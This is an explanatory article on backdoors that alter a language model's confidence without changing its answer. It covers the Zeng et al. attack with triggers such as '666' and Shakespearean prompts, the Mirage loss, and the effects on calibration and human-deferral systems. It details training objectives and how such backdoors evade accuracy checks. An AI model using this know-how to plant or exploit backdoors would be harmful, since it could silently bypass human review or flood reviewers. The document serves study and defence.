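# Backdoors that change a language model's confidence but not its answer

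## Confidence, calibration and backdoors in language models

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase or a particular style of writing. Otherwise, the model works as its users expect. Most research on backdoors in language models is about triggers that change the answer, making the model give a wrong label or agree with a false claim. Much less is about triggers that change only the probability the model assigns to its answer. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) built backdoors of this second kind into four language models. They trained the models to spread their probability almost evenly over the options when a multiple-choice question contained the trigger, while keeping the same option most probable. This matters because some software uses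 these probabilities to decide whether to act on an answer or pass the question to a person.

### How scores become probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results:

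$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$. For a multiple-choice question, researchers commonly instruct the model to reply with a letter only, then apply the softmax to only the scores of the answer letters. The result is the answer distribution. The option with the highest probability is the top answer, and its probability is the model's confidence.

Suppose the scores for A, B, C and D are 4, 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives A a probability of 0.83, so the top answer is A and the confidence is 0.83. Entropy describes the whole distribution in one number:

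$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely, at $\ln 4$ or about 1.39 for four options. In the example it is 0.60.

Dividing all four scores by 4 keeps them in the same order, so A is still on top, but the confidence falls by half. This is called temperature scaling, and it is a standard correction for overconfident models. *SupportCal* (2026) states that dividing every score by the same positive number never changes the top answer. The softmax can therefore give the same answer with different levels of confidence, and an uncertainty backdoor exploits this.

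| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| The same scores divided by 4 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 1.31 |
| Nearly even, A still on top | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.38 |

The bottom row is roughly the kind of distribution that Zeng and colleagues trained their models to give on triggered questions.

Measuring a model's confidence from the probabilities of answer letters can be misleading. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, found that Jais, a model adapted to Arabic, often put its probability on Arabic letters when the scoring used Latin ones. On a sample of 50 Arabic questions, the Latin letters received only about half of the total probability. Confidence is harder to measure this way in models that reason at length before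 answering. According to *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), letter probabilities at the first token do not measure the probability of the answer such a model eventually writes.

Many users never see these probabilities and instead ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to do this on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and got 79% right. Stated confidence and softmax confidence can differ a good deal within one model, so a backdoor that changes softmax confidence may not change stated confidence.

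### Calibration

A model is well calibrated when its confidence agrees with how often it is right: of all the answers it gives at 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, counting each group in proportion to its size:

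$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

with $n_b$ the number of answers in group $b$ and $N$ the total. Ten invented answers show how it works.

| Group | Answers in it | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.96 right, 0.94 right, 0.90 wrong, 0.88 right, 0.82 wrong | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
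| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.76 right, 0.70 right, 0.64 wrong | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.54 right, 0.46 wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.16, and nearly all of it comes from the most confident group. Suppose a trigger flattens all ten answer distributions to a confidence of 0.28. Six of the ten answers are still right, but the ECE doubles to 0.32. If the trigger instead sharpens the distributions to a confidence of 0.99, the ECE is 0.39.

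In a third case, every confidence is set to exactly 0.60. The ECE drops to zero because the average confidence now matches the accuracy, but the confidence no longer gives any hint about which four answers are wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) makes this general point about ECE. If a backdoor has this effect, someone who monitors only ECE could mistake the tampered model for an improved one.

Models can be badly calibrated before anyone attacks them. Mariya tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,816 English medical exam questions. Its mean confidence was 0.95 but it got only 56% right, for an ECE of 0.386. Temperature scaling with a single temperature of about 8.7 cut the ECE to 0.068. The same treatment gave Jais an ECE of 0.042 on Arabic questions, but its confidence was then close to chance level on nearly every question. Its confidence also did little to separate right answers from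 wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the margin between its top two options was larger for the right answer only 58% of the time. A study of a backdoor therefore needs the model's ordinary calibration as a baseline, and preferably a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. ECE values from different papers are also hard to compare because the number of confidence groups varies (Mariya used fifteen, *SupportCal* ten).

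Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a set of answers built to contain the correct one at a stated rate, such as 90%. For each of a group of questions with known answers, the method records one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct option. It then sets a cutoff so that about 90% of these values are at or below it. For a new question, the set contains every option whose value is at or below the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.80, the three distributions in the first table would give sets of one, two and four options. The 90% rate holds on average, provided the new questions are statistically interchangeable with the ones used to set the cutoff.

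In Mariya's tests, the sets contained the right answer at a rate within 0.006 of the target in all 24 settings, but they were often too large to be very useful. At the 90% level, Qwen's sets for English questions held an average of 2.5 of the 4 options. Zeng and colleagues use set size alongside entropy as a measure of uncertainty. The guarantee doesn't hold for triggered questions because they are not interchangeable with clean ones. A flattening trigger puts every option in the set, while a sharpening trigger can exclude the right answer.

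### Systems that answer or defer

Altered confidence does harm when software acts on it. In the simplest rule, described in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the system answers on its own when confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise defers to a human. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers itself, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Model providers recommend this practice to their customers. Google's developer guide *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives the example of accepting a classification only above 90% confidence. OpenAI's now-archived guide *Using logprobs* (2023) suggests tagging news headlines automatically above a threshold and sending the others for manual review. It adds that confidence measures certainty in the classification, not whether the classification is correct.

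Deferral can greatly reduce errors. When Mariya let Qwen answer only the fifth of the English questions on which it was most confident, its error rate fell from 44% to 10%. The fallback can also be a stronger model. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a small Claude model graded educational assessments and passed its low-confidence decisions to a larger one. This cut cost by 76% and median waiting time by 61% compared with using the large model for every decision. The researchers chose the threshold on the same data they tested on, so a deployed system might save somewhat less.

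*LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) describes a complete system of this type, an assistant that handles price quotes for business customers. After each message or change in costs, a first model chooses whether to commit to the quote, commit with conditions, or hold, and separately whether to escalate to a manager. Its choices stand if its confidence is at least 0.739 on commitment and 0.619 on escalation. Otherwise a second model reasons about the case, and its answer is used only if its confidence reaches 0.997. If it doesn't, the salesperson decides. Ordinary code sends any quote that breaks the pricing rules to a manager, whatever the models output. In 1,512 simulated decisions, the rules sent 42.5% to the manager, the system decided 38.0% without a person, and 19.5% went to the salesperson.

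Nobody has put a backdoor into this system, but we can predict from its published thresholds what one would do. Flattening the first model's answer distribution would leave its confidence just above one third on the three-way question and just above one half on escalation, too low to settle either. Every decision that the pricing rules had not already caught would then go to the second model. That model seldom reached a confidence of 0.997 (it settled only 1.5% of commitment decisions), so the salesperson's share would rise from 19.5% towards 57.5%. The assistant's choices would be as good as before, but almost nobody would benefit from them. A trigger that sharpened the distribution would instead push doubtful cases over the threshold, and no person would look at them. The hard rules would hold in both cases because they do not depend on the models' probabilities.

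Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, draw the same distinction for models without a backdoor, finding that overconfidence leads to errors and excess uncertainty leads to needless escalation. The damage also depends on how informative the model's confidence was before the attack. *System Switch* (2026) found that deferring the least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model beat deferring the same number at random only where the first model's confidence was informative. A backdoor that scrambled uninformative confidence would therefore do little harm to deferral.

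### Ordinary backdoors and uncertainty backdoors

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example of an ordinary backdoor, which changes the model's answer. Khilar trained a small model on questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?", in which the user often suggests a wrong answer, such as Quito. The training taught the model to reply "Lima" anyway. In a fraction of the training examples, called poisoned examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the desired reply to agree with the user's suggestion. The trained model corrects the user unless the phrase is there, in which case it agrees with Quito. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes another well-known design, in which the rare string "cf" makes a text classifier label any text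 "negative".

Researchers judge such a backdoor by its clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right, and a stealthy backdoor leaves it unchanged (about 0.88 in Khilar's models). Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, which here means following the user's wrong suggestion. A working backdoor of this kind has a rate close to 1.

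When the trigger is present, an uncertainty backdoor changes the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers but not the answer it gives. The ordinary attack success rate doesn't apply, because the attacker has no target answer. Zeng and colleagues therefore count a success whenever the model's uncertainty on a question rises, and they compare accuracy with and without the trigger to check that the answers stay the same.

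A test that counts any drop in confidence can treat a drop from 0.83 to 0.82 the same as a drop to 0.28. Similar accuracy also does not show that the model gave the same answers. When Mariya changed which letters counted as Jais's reply on the Arabic questions, the top answer changed on 35% of them, but accuracy moved by only about one percentage point. Comparing the top answer on each question shows directly whether the answers stayed the same.

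Other attacks shift confidence without changing the model. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) add a small, specially computed disturbance to each input of an image classifier at test time, which changes the classifier's confidence but not its predicted label. An uncertainty backdoor is in the weights, so any input that contains the trigger activates it, even one from a user who has never heard of the attack.

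## How training can move confidence and leave the top answer in place

To install an uncertainty backdoor, an attacker has to change how spread out the answer distribution is, hold the top answer fixed, and confine the change to triggered inputs. Let $p_0(i \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives option $i$ on input $x$, and $p_\theta(i \mid x)$ the probability after the attacker's training. Let $q$ be the target distribution, the answer distribution the attacker trains the model to give on triggered inputs. For a triggered input the aim is

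$$p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \approx q(\cdot \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_i\, p_\theta(i \mid x) = \arg\max_i\, p_0(i \mid x),$$

where $\arg\max$ picks out the option with the highest probability. For a clean input, nothing should change:

$$p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_0(\cdot \mid x).$$

The last condition covers the whole distribution, not only the top answer. Training that kept every answer on clean inputs but raised the model's confidence in all of them to 0.99 would fail this condition, and anyone with a record of the model's ordinary confidence could notice the change.

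Whether the answer stays the same also depends on what it is compared with. Zeng and colleagues used a style as the trigger, rewriting some prompts in Shakespearean English, which could change even the original model's answers to some questions. Their comparison of accuracy with and without the trigger therefore mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of the training. Running the original model on the triggered prompts as well would separate the two. If the trigger is instead a kind of input, such as loan applications from one group of people, no clean version of the same application exists, so the only possible comparison is between the original and trained models on identical input.

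### A temperature with a switch

The simplest model of such a backdoor is a temperature that changes when the trigger is present. Ordinary temperature scaling divides the scores on every question, whereas a backdoor would do so only on triggered ones. An option's score equals the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that all the options share, so we can apply a temperature $T$ directly to the probabilities:

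$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 4 takes the fourth root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 0.25 takes the fourth power instead.

| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no trigger) | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.11 |
| 4 (flattening) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 1.36 |
| 0.25 (sharpening) | 0.954 | 0.041 | 0.005 | under 0.001 | 0.20 |

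This keeps all four options in order, although only the top answer needs to stay in place. It also leaves a trace of the original confidence. If the model had put 0.97 on A and 0.01 on each of the others, a temperature of 4 would lower its confidence only to 0.51, compared with 0.32 for the question in the table. Someone who ranked the triggered questions by confidence would still find many of the answers the model was originally surer of near the top. Training towards one fixed target removes that trace because it gives every triggered question the same confidence.

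A phrase in the prompt can't change a language model's temperature setting, so the attacker has to make the weights produce a similar effect. Weights can implement a related kind of switch. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Confidential Guardian* that any feed-forward classifier can be extended with neurons that detect whether chosen input features lie within set bounds. If they do, the extra neurons add a fixed amount to each class score. Otherwise, the scores stay unchanged.

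A fixed addition does not suit multiple-choice questions because the right letter varies. Adding (0, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5) to the scores (4, 2, 1, 0) cuts the confidence in A from 0.83 to 0.35, but adding the same numbers to (0, 1, 2, 4) raises the confidence in D from 0.83 to 0.95. The change therefore has to depend on the question. Rabanser and colleagues call their construction cumbersome in practice and use training instead.

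### The two published objectives

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to lower a number called the loss. Both published methods build their loss from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they match and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. From the even distribution over four answers to (0.55, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05), the divergence is 0.33, and in the other direction it is 0.28.

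For a question with $K$ options and original answer $a$, the loss of Zeng and colleagues is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, D(U \,\|\, p) - \ln p_a .$$

Here $U$ is the uniform distribution, with $1/K$ on each option, and $\lambda$ is a weight the attacker chooses. The divergence term falls as the model's distribution gets closer to uniform. The cross-entropy term falls as the model puts more probability on the original answer, from 1.31 at a probability of 0.27 to 0.05 at 0.95.

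The divergence term alone would not preserve the top answer. *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021), a paper on calibrating ordinary classifiers, proves that $D(U \,\|\, p)$ differs by at most $\ln K$ from the average gap between the highest score and all the scores. For the scores 4, 2, 1 and 0, the average gap is 2.25 and the divergence is 1.05. Lowering the divergence therefore shrinks all the gaps, including the top answer's lead over the runner-up, and only the cross-entropy term preserves that lead.

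Both terms come from ordinary machine learning. Developers often train classifiers with label smoothing, which mixes a little of the even distribution into each label to keep the model from becoming overconfident. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) points out that this amounts to adding $D(U \,\|\, p)$ to the usual loss. (The printed formula subtracts the divergence, which must be a slip.) On triggered questions, Zeng and colleagues' loss is much stronger label smoothing. The 2017 paper also suggested trying targets other than the even distribution in later work.

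Rabanser and colleagues use such a target in an attack they call Mirage, which they tested on image and tabular classifiers, not on language models. For an input whose correct label is $y$, the target is

$$t_\varepsilon(i) = \begin{cases} \varepsilon + \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{K} & \text{if } i = y,\\[2mm] \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{K} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The number $\varepsilon$ runs from 0 to 1 and is how much more probability the target gives the correct label than each other label. At 0 the target gives every label the same probability, and at 1 it puts all the probability on the correct label, so the same formula can describe sharpening. The loss is $D(p \,\|\, t_\varepsilon)$ on inputs in the chosen group and ordinary cross-entropy on the rest. The tilt toward the correct label is needed to preserve accuracy. When Rabanser and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0, accuracy on the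 targeted images of willow trees fell from 92% to 6%, close to guessing among 20 classes.

The paper's appendix sketches targets that spread the remaining probability unevenly, which can defeat the purpose if one takes the formulas literally. One variant gives probability zero to options that nobody would plausibly mistake for the right one. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so $D(p \,\|\, t)$ would be infinite on every input. Another variant gives the correct label probability $\varepsilon$ and divides $1-\varepsilon$ among the others by chosen weights. With three options, equal weights and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.15, the correct label gets 0.15 and each wrong one gets 0.425, so the target itself changes the answer.

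### The order of the divergence

Zeng and colleagues put the target first, in $D(U \,\|\, p)$, while Rabanser and colleagues put the model's distribution first. With a uniform target, $D(p \,\|\, U)$ equals $\ln K$ minus the entropy of $p$, as *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) derives, so lowering this divergence is the same as raising the entropy. Researchers call a loss with this term a confidence penalty, and *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) restates that reversing the divergence turns label smoothing into that penalty.

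Both orders of the divergence reach their minimum when the model matches the target, but training gets there differently with each. The table gives each divergence at two levels of starting confidence, for a question with four options where the target gives every option the same probability and the model's three lower options are equally likely. The slope is how fast the divergence changes with the top option's score, and a larger slope produces a larger correction at each training step.

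| Starting confidence | $D(U \Vert p)$ | Slope | $D(p \Vert U)$ | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 2.08 | 0.72 | 1.22 | 0.13 |
| 0.9997 | 5.52 | 0.75 | 1.38 | 0.003 |

With the target first, the correction stays strong however sure the model is, but with the model first, it almost vanishes once the model is nearly certain. Training would then start very slowly on the questions where confidence has to fall the most. Rabanser and colleagues calibrated their models with temperature scaling before the attack, which would tend to lower extreme confidence and may have reduced the problem. Neither paper compares the two orders.

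### How the objectives are related

Suppose that both terms of the first loss act on the same triggered question. Leaving out a constant, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\Bigl(1 + \frac{\lambda}{K}\Bigr)\ln p_a \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i \neq a} \ln p_i .$$

This is a weighted sum of negative logarithms, and the weights add up to $1+\lambda$. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the sum is smallest when each probability is proportional to its weight. (At the minimum, the ratio of weight to probability has to be the same for every option, or moving a little probability from one option to another would lower the loss.) The result is

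$$p_a = \frac{1 + \lambda/K}{1+\lambda}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda/K}{1+\lambda} \quad (i \neq a).$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 1/(1+\lambda)$ in Mirage's target gives the same numbers, with the original answer in place of the correct label. So the two losses lead to the same family of distributions, and an attacker can choose one by setting either $\lambda$ or $\varepsilon$.

| $\lambda$ | $\varepsilon$ | Top answer, 4 options | Each other option, 4 options | Top answer, 6 options |
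|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.917 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.583 |
| 5.7 | 0.15 | 0.363 | 0.213 | 0.292 |
| 36.5 | 0.027 | 0.270 | 0.243 | 0.189 |

The $\lambda$ in the top row is about as strong as ordinary label smoothing. The model stays fairly confident even with equal weights on the two terms, in the second row, so flattening the probabilities takes a much larger $\lambda$. Zeng and colleagues illustrate their attack with a question about where the Louvre is. The model gives Paris 0.93 without the trigger, and gives the four options 0.27, 0.23, 0.25 and 0.25 with it. These numbers are only illustrative, but a top answer of 0.27 would require a $\lambda$ of about 36. Another of their diagrams has 0.29 on the top answer, which would require about 18. They call $\lambda$ a hyperparameter, a setting chosen by whoever runs the training, and give no value for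 it. Their training questions had six options, so the last column is closer to what they would have seen.

Rabanser and colleagues also use a weight called $\lambda$ in one version of their loss, but for a different purpose. It multiplies the loss on the chosen group, while $1-\lambda$ multiplies the loss on all other inputs. Each input falls under only one of the two losses, so changing $\lambda$ doesn't change the target. It only affects which loss takes priority when the network cannot satisfy both.

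### Which examples each term covers

The derivation depends on the cross-entropy term acting on triggered questions, but the formula Zeng and colleagues give for that term does not specify which questions it covers. Their poisoned examples carry an answer as well as a target distribution, which suggests that both terms apply to them, but elsewhere they describe the recorded answers as ground truth for the clean set. If the cross-entropy term covers only clean questions, only the divergence from the even distribution acts on triggered ones. The minimum then has no top answer, and any remaining lead would come from incomplete training.

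An appendix partly resolves this. The code uses a KL divergence instead of the cross-entropy, and the target for triggered questions spreads probability evenly across the options, except for a little extra on the correct answer. (The appendix refers to the answer's "entropy", but a single option has only a probability.) Rabanser and colleagues later formulated the same target, so the extra probability, rather than a separate term, must keep the answer in place.

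The same uncertainty affects clean questions. Zeng and colleagues first record the model's own answers and then, in the cross-entropy version, use them as labels. The label then always matches the model's original top answer, and the loss keeps falling as confidence in that answer approaches 1. With enough training, the model would become more confident on clean questions, violating the condition that nothing changes there. Correct labels have a weaker effect of this kind, because the loss penalizes confident wrong answers. Using the KL divergence from the model's recorded distribution avoids the problem, because that loss is lowest when the distribution hasn't changed. Their introduction also describes the aim as keeping the clean distribution unchanged.

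It is also unclear which answer the attack preserves. The main text uses the model's recorded answers, but the appendix refers to the correct answer, and Rabanser and colleagues tilt their target towards the correct label throughout. The choice matters only where the model was wrong, because a tilt towards the correct label then trains it to replace its answer with the correct one. For a model that gets 60% of questions right, this applies to the other 40%. A check that looks only for lower accuracy would miss these switches, because they raise accuracy.

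### When the answer does not stay the same

Even a model that meets the definition perfectly may give users different answers when the trigger is present, depending on how the software turns probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it returns the top answer however small its lead. Many applications sample instead, drawing each token at random according to its probability. In the Louvre illustration, sampling would return Paris 93% of the time without the trigger and 27% of the time with it.

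A backdoor that flattens a model's confidence can also reduce its accuracy to near chance if the application samples its answers. Suppose a model's top answer is right on 60% of four-option questions, and the trigger changes every distribution to 0.27 on the top answer and 0.243 on each of the others. Greedy decoding still gets 60%, but sampling gets about 26%, barely better than guessing.

Sampling at a low temperature, a common way to make output more predictable, does little to offset flattening. At a sampling temperature of 0.2, the unflattened Paris answer would come up practically every time, but the flattened one would come up only 36% of the time. Taking the most common of many sampled answers would work eventually, but the lead of 0.27 over 0.243 is so small that it would take nearly 3,000 draws to reach two standard errors. Sharpening makes sampled answers agree more often. In the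 example with a temperature of 0.25, sampling returns A about 95% of the time instead of 55%, so software that estimates the model's certainty from how often repeated answers agree would also get too high a value.

Near-ties can change the answer even with greedy decoding, because training only approximates its target and a small error can reverse a narrow lead. In the Louvre illustration, the attack reduces the lead of Paris's score over the runner-up's from 3.4 to about 0.08. Rabanser and colleagues similarly note that a smaller $\varepsilon$ lowers confidence further, but that labels start to flip if $\varepsilon$ is too small relative to the spread of the model's outputs around the target.

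The top answer is even harder to preserve on questions that were close before the attack. If the original model gives two options 0.31 and 0.30, an exact change of temperature would keep them in order. A tilted target requires the trained model to identify which option was narrowly ahead and widen its lead, on questions it never saw in training. Some of these answers will probably flip. Accuracy may barely change, because neither option was much more likely than the other to be right. A question-by-question comparison, sorted by the size of the original lead, would show where the flips occur.

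The condition is much stricter for long answers. Under greedy decoding, the text stays the same only if the top token stays the same at every step, and after one change the model continues from different words. If each step had a 99% chance of keeping its top token, a 100-token answer would stay the same about 37% of the time. Sampling makes an identical answer far less likely. A given sequence of ten tokens, each with probability 0.27, comes up about twice in a million tries.

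The right target for free text is also unclear. A model might split its probability between "Paris" and "It is in Paris", which is uncertainty about wording, not about the museum's location. Semantic entropy, a measure that Zeng and colleagues mention, accounts for shared meaning for this reason, but neither objective does. Zeng and colleagues limit their attack to multiple choice and acknowledge that uncertainty in generated text has no settled definition, partly because people value some of the variation as creativity.

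Neither loss includes a term for the confidence a model states in words, so a model could give "Paris" a probability of 0.27 and still write that it is 95% sure. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether the attack also changes stated confidence. An attacker who wanted to control stated confidence would more naturally train the model to write a chosen number whenever the trigger appears. That is an ordinary backdoor with a text target, so the usual attack success rate applies. It would not need to flatten the answer's probabilities, so "Paris" could stay at 0.93 and remain the usual answer under sampling as well as greedy decoding.

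## Flattening the answer distribution with a trigger phrase

In July 2024, Zeng and colleagues gave the first direct demonstration that a trigger can flatten a language model's answer distribution. To their knowledge, it was the first backdoor attack on a language model's confidence. Earlier attacks targeted the uncertainty of other neural networks. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, by Galil and El-Yaniv, describes one that makes a network more confident in its wrong predictions than in its right ones without changing its accuracy. Zeng and colleagues applied the idea to language models and made the effect depend on a trigger.

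### What the attacker can do

The attacker in this study fine-tunes a clean, trained model on a dataset built from public sources, and does not need to know the developers' pretraining data or settings. The attacker wants a model that people regard as well calibrated to become badly miscalibrated whenever the trigger appears. Zeng and colleagues argue that such a backdoor is hard to detect because the answers stay the same.

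The attacker also has to control the training procedure. The method trains the model towards a whole distribution over answers, while ordinary training data give one correct answer per question, so the attacker must supply the loss as well as the questions. Someone who could only add altered questions to another organization's data could not use the method as published. It suits an attacker who fine-tunes a model privately and then distributes it.

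The prompts in the study open with an instruction, which explains that the question has six possible answers and asks for the letter only. A passage, a question and the options follow, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". Zeng and colleagues tried a different trigger in each of three places:

- **An inserted string.** They put "666" directly before "Answer:".
- **A changed ending.** They replaced "Answer:" with "The answer is". The paper calls this a syntactic trigger, and one of its diagrams suggests another version that turns active sentences into passive ones, but the printed example uses the changed ending.
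- **A style.** GPT-4 rewrote the opening instruction in Shakespearean English, beginning "Hark! Prithee, consider this query". The question itself stayed in modern English.

The paper doesn't discuss who would put each of its three triggers into a real prompt. Nobody is likely to type "666" in front of "Answer:" by accident, so the attacker or an accomplice would have to put it there. But an innocent developer might well use "The answer is" in a prompt template, and every question sent through that template would then activate the backdoor. The Shakespearean trigger sits in the instruction, which the developer usually writes, so an ordinary user of the finished product might have no way to activate it.

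### Models and questions

Zeng and colleagues attacked four open models already trained to follow instructions: Llama3-8B, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

The questions came from an existing benchmark for uncertainty in language models, which covers five tasks. The researchers trained the model on 500 questions from each of four tasks: general knowledge (MMLU), reading comprehension about everyday stories (CosmosQA), choosing the most likely continuation of an event (HellaSwag), and choosing a suitable reply in a dialogue (HaluDial). Half of the training prompts contained the trigger. The researchers kept the fifth task, choosing the best summary of a document, for testing, so an effect there would show that the backdoor carries over to at least one new kind of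 question.

Every question had four ordinary options plus "I don't know" and "None of the above". The flat target is a little odd because an even distribution over these six options puts a third of the probability on the two that decline to pick an answer, and a model in real use may not have such options.

The paper doesn't give the number of test questions, but every accuracy and success rate on this task is a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, which fits a set of 500.

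### Main results

Zeng and colleagues measured the attack's success in two ways and reported the lower rate. In the first test, the attack succeeds on a question if the attacked model's entropy is higher with the trigger than without it. In the second, which uses conformal prediction, it succeeds if the attacked model's set of answers is larger than the original model's for the same question.

The table gives accuracy without and with the trigger, followed by the success rate, all in percent. Both accuracies belong to the attacked model.

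| Model | "666" | "The answer is" | Shakespearean instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 62.6 → 64.2; success 100 | 61.0 → 59.8; success 100 | 62.4 → 64.0; success 100 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.0 → 53.2; success 100 | 60.2 → 61.0; success 100 | 59.2 → 61.0; success 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 63.4; success 100 | 72.8 → 71.0; success 100 | 70.6 → 70.4; success 100 |
| Yi-34B | 73.8 → 76.8; success 97.2 | 75.2 → 75.8; success 96.4 | 74.4 → 72.4; success 93.6 |

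The success rates are close to perfect for every trigger, including the two that read as ordinary, if sometimes archaic, English. With the inserted string, Mistral's accuracy fell by 11.2 points and Qwen's by 6.8, but neither fell by more than 1.8 with the other triggers. (One chart in the paper shows Mistral at 69.4% with the string, but the detailed table and another chart both show 63.4%.) Zeng and colleagues report one result per setting, with no repeated runs, so it isn't clear whether the string caused the larger drops or those two training runs happened to go badly.

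Accuracy without the trigger also varies. The prompts should be identical in all three columns, so the differences along a row suggest that each trigger had its own attacked model. The three Mistral models scored 74.6%, 72.8% and 70.6%. The highest and lowest are 4 points apart, so at least one must differ from the original model by 2 points or more on untriggered questions. Zeng and colleagues say that they found the attacked models' accuracy on clean data very close to the originals', but they don't print the original figures. They also don't give numbers comparing clean confidence before and after the attack, which would be a stricter check.

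### How flat is flat?

In the Louvre illustration, the trigger moves the four options from 0.93, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02 to 0.27, 0.23, 0.25 and 0.25. In nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural ones, the two entropies are

$$H_{\text{clean}} = -(0.93\ln 0.93 + 0.03\ln 0.03 + 2 \times 0.02\ln 0.02) \approx 0.33,$$

$$H_{\text{triggered}} = -(0.27\ln 0.27 + 0.23\ln 0.23 + 2 \times 0.25\ln 0.25) \approx 1.38.$$

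The triggered distribution is close to the maximum entropy for four options, which is 1.39. Paris's lead barely lowers the entropy, which is what makes the attack possible. But entropy can't be used to check the answer, because swapping the probabilities of the first two options, to 0.23 and 0.27, would make the top answer wrong without changing the entropy.

The illustration isn't a measurement, however. The paper charts the average entropies before and after the attack but doesn't give the values, either on the charts or in a table. The success rates show how many questions had their answer distributions shifted, but not how far.

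If the trigger had no systematic effect and only changed the probabilities slightly at random, entropy would rise on about half of the questions and fall on the rest. The entropy test would then give a success rate of about 50%, so the baseline is 50% rather than zero. A rate of 100% on several hundred questions can't be luck, and it is good evidence that the trigger pushes entropy in the intended direction on every question.

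However, entropy can rise without confidence falling. If a distribution changes from (0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01) to (0.60, 0.14, 0.13, 0.13), its entropy rises from 0.79 to 1.11, but its confidence also rises, from 0.50 to 0.60. The entropy test would count this as a success for an attacker who wanted the model to look less sure, even though a system that accepts answers above a confidence threshold would be more likely to accept this one. The test can't distinguish such cases from real drops in confidence, though I expect few of them in practice because the target distribution is flat everywhere.

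The set-size test is stricter in one respect. It counts a set that stays the same size as a failure, so random changes would score below 50%. But it treats growth from one option to two the same as growth from one to six, and the result depends heavily on the cutoff. When six options each have a probability of about 0.17, one minus the probability is about 0.83 for all of them. A cutoff of 0.90 would let every option into the set, while a cutoff of 0.80 would let in none, and a perfectly flattened question would count as a failed attack. Zeng and colleagues follow the procedure of the benchmark that supplied their questions, but they don't report the error rate they chose or describe the questions they used to set the cutoff.

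The entropy test compares the attacked model's answer distributions on clean and triggered questions. Anything that made the model more confident on clean questions would therefore raise the score, even if its distributions on triggered questions were no flatter than the original model's. The set-size test avoids this problem by using the original model as its baseline. Neither test runs the original model on the triggered prompts as a control.

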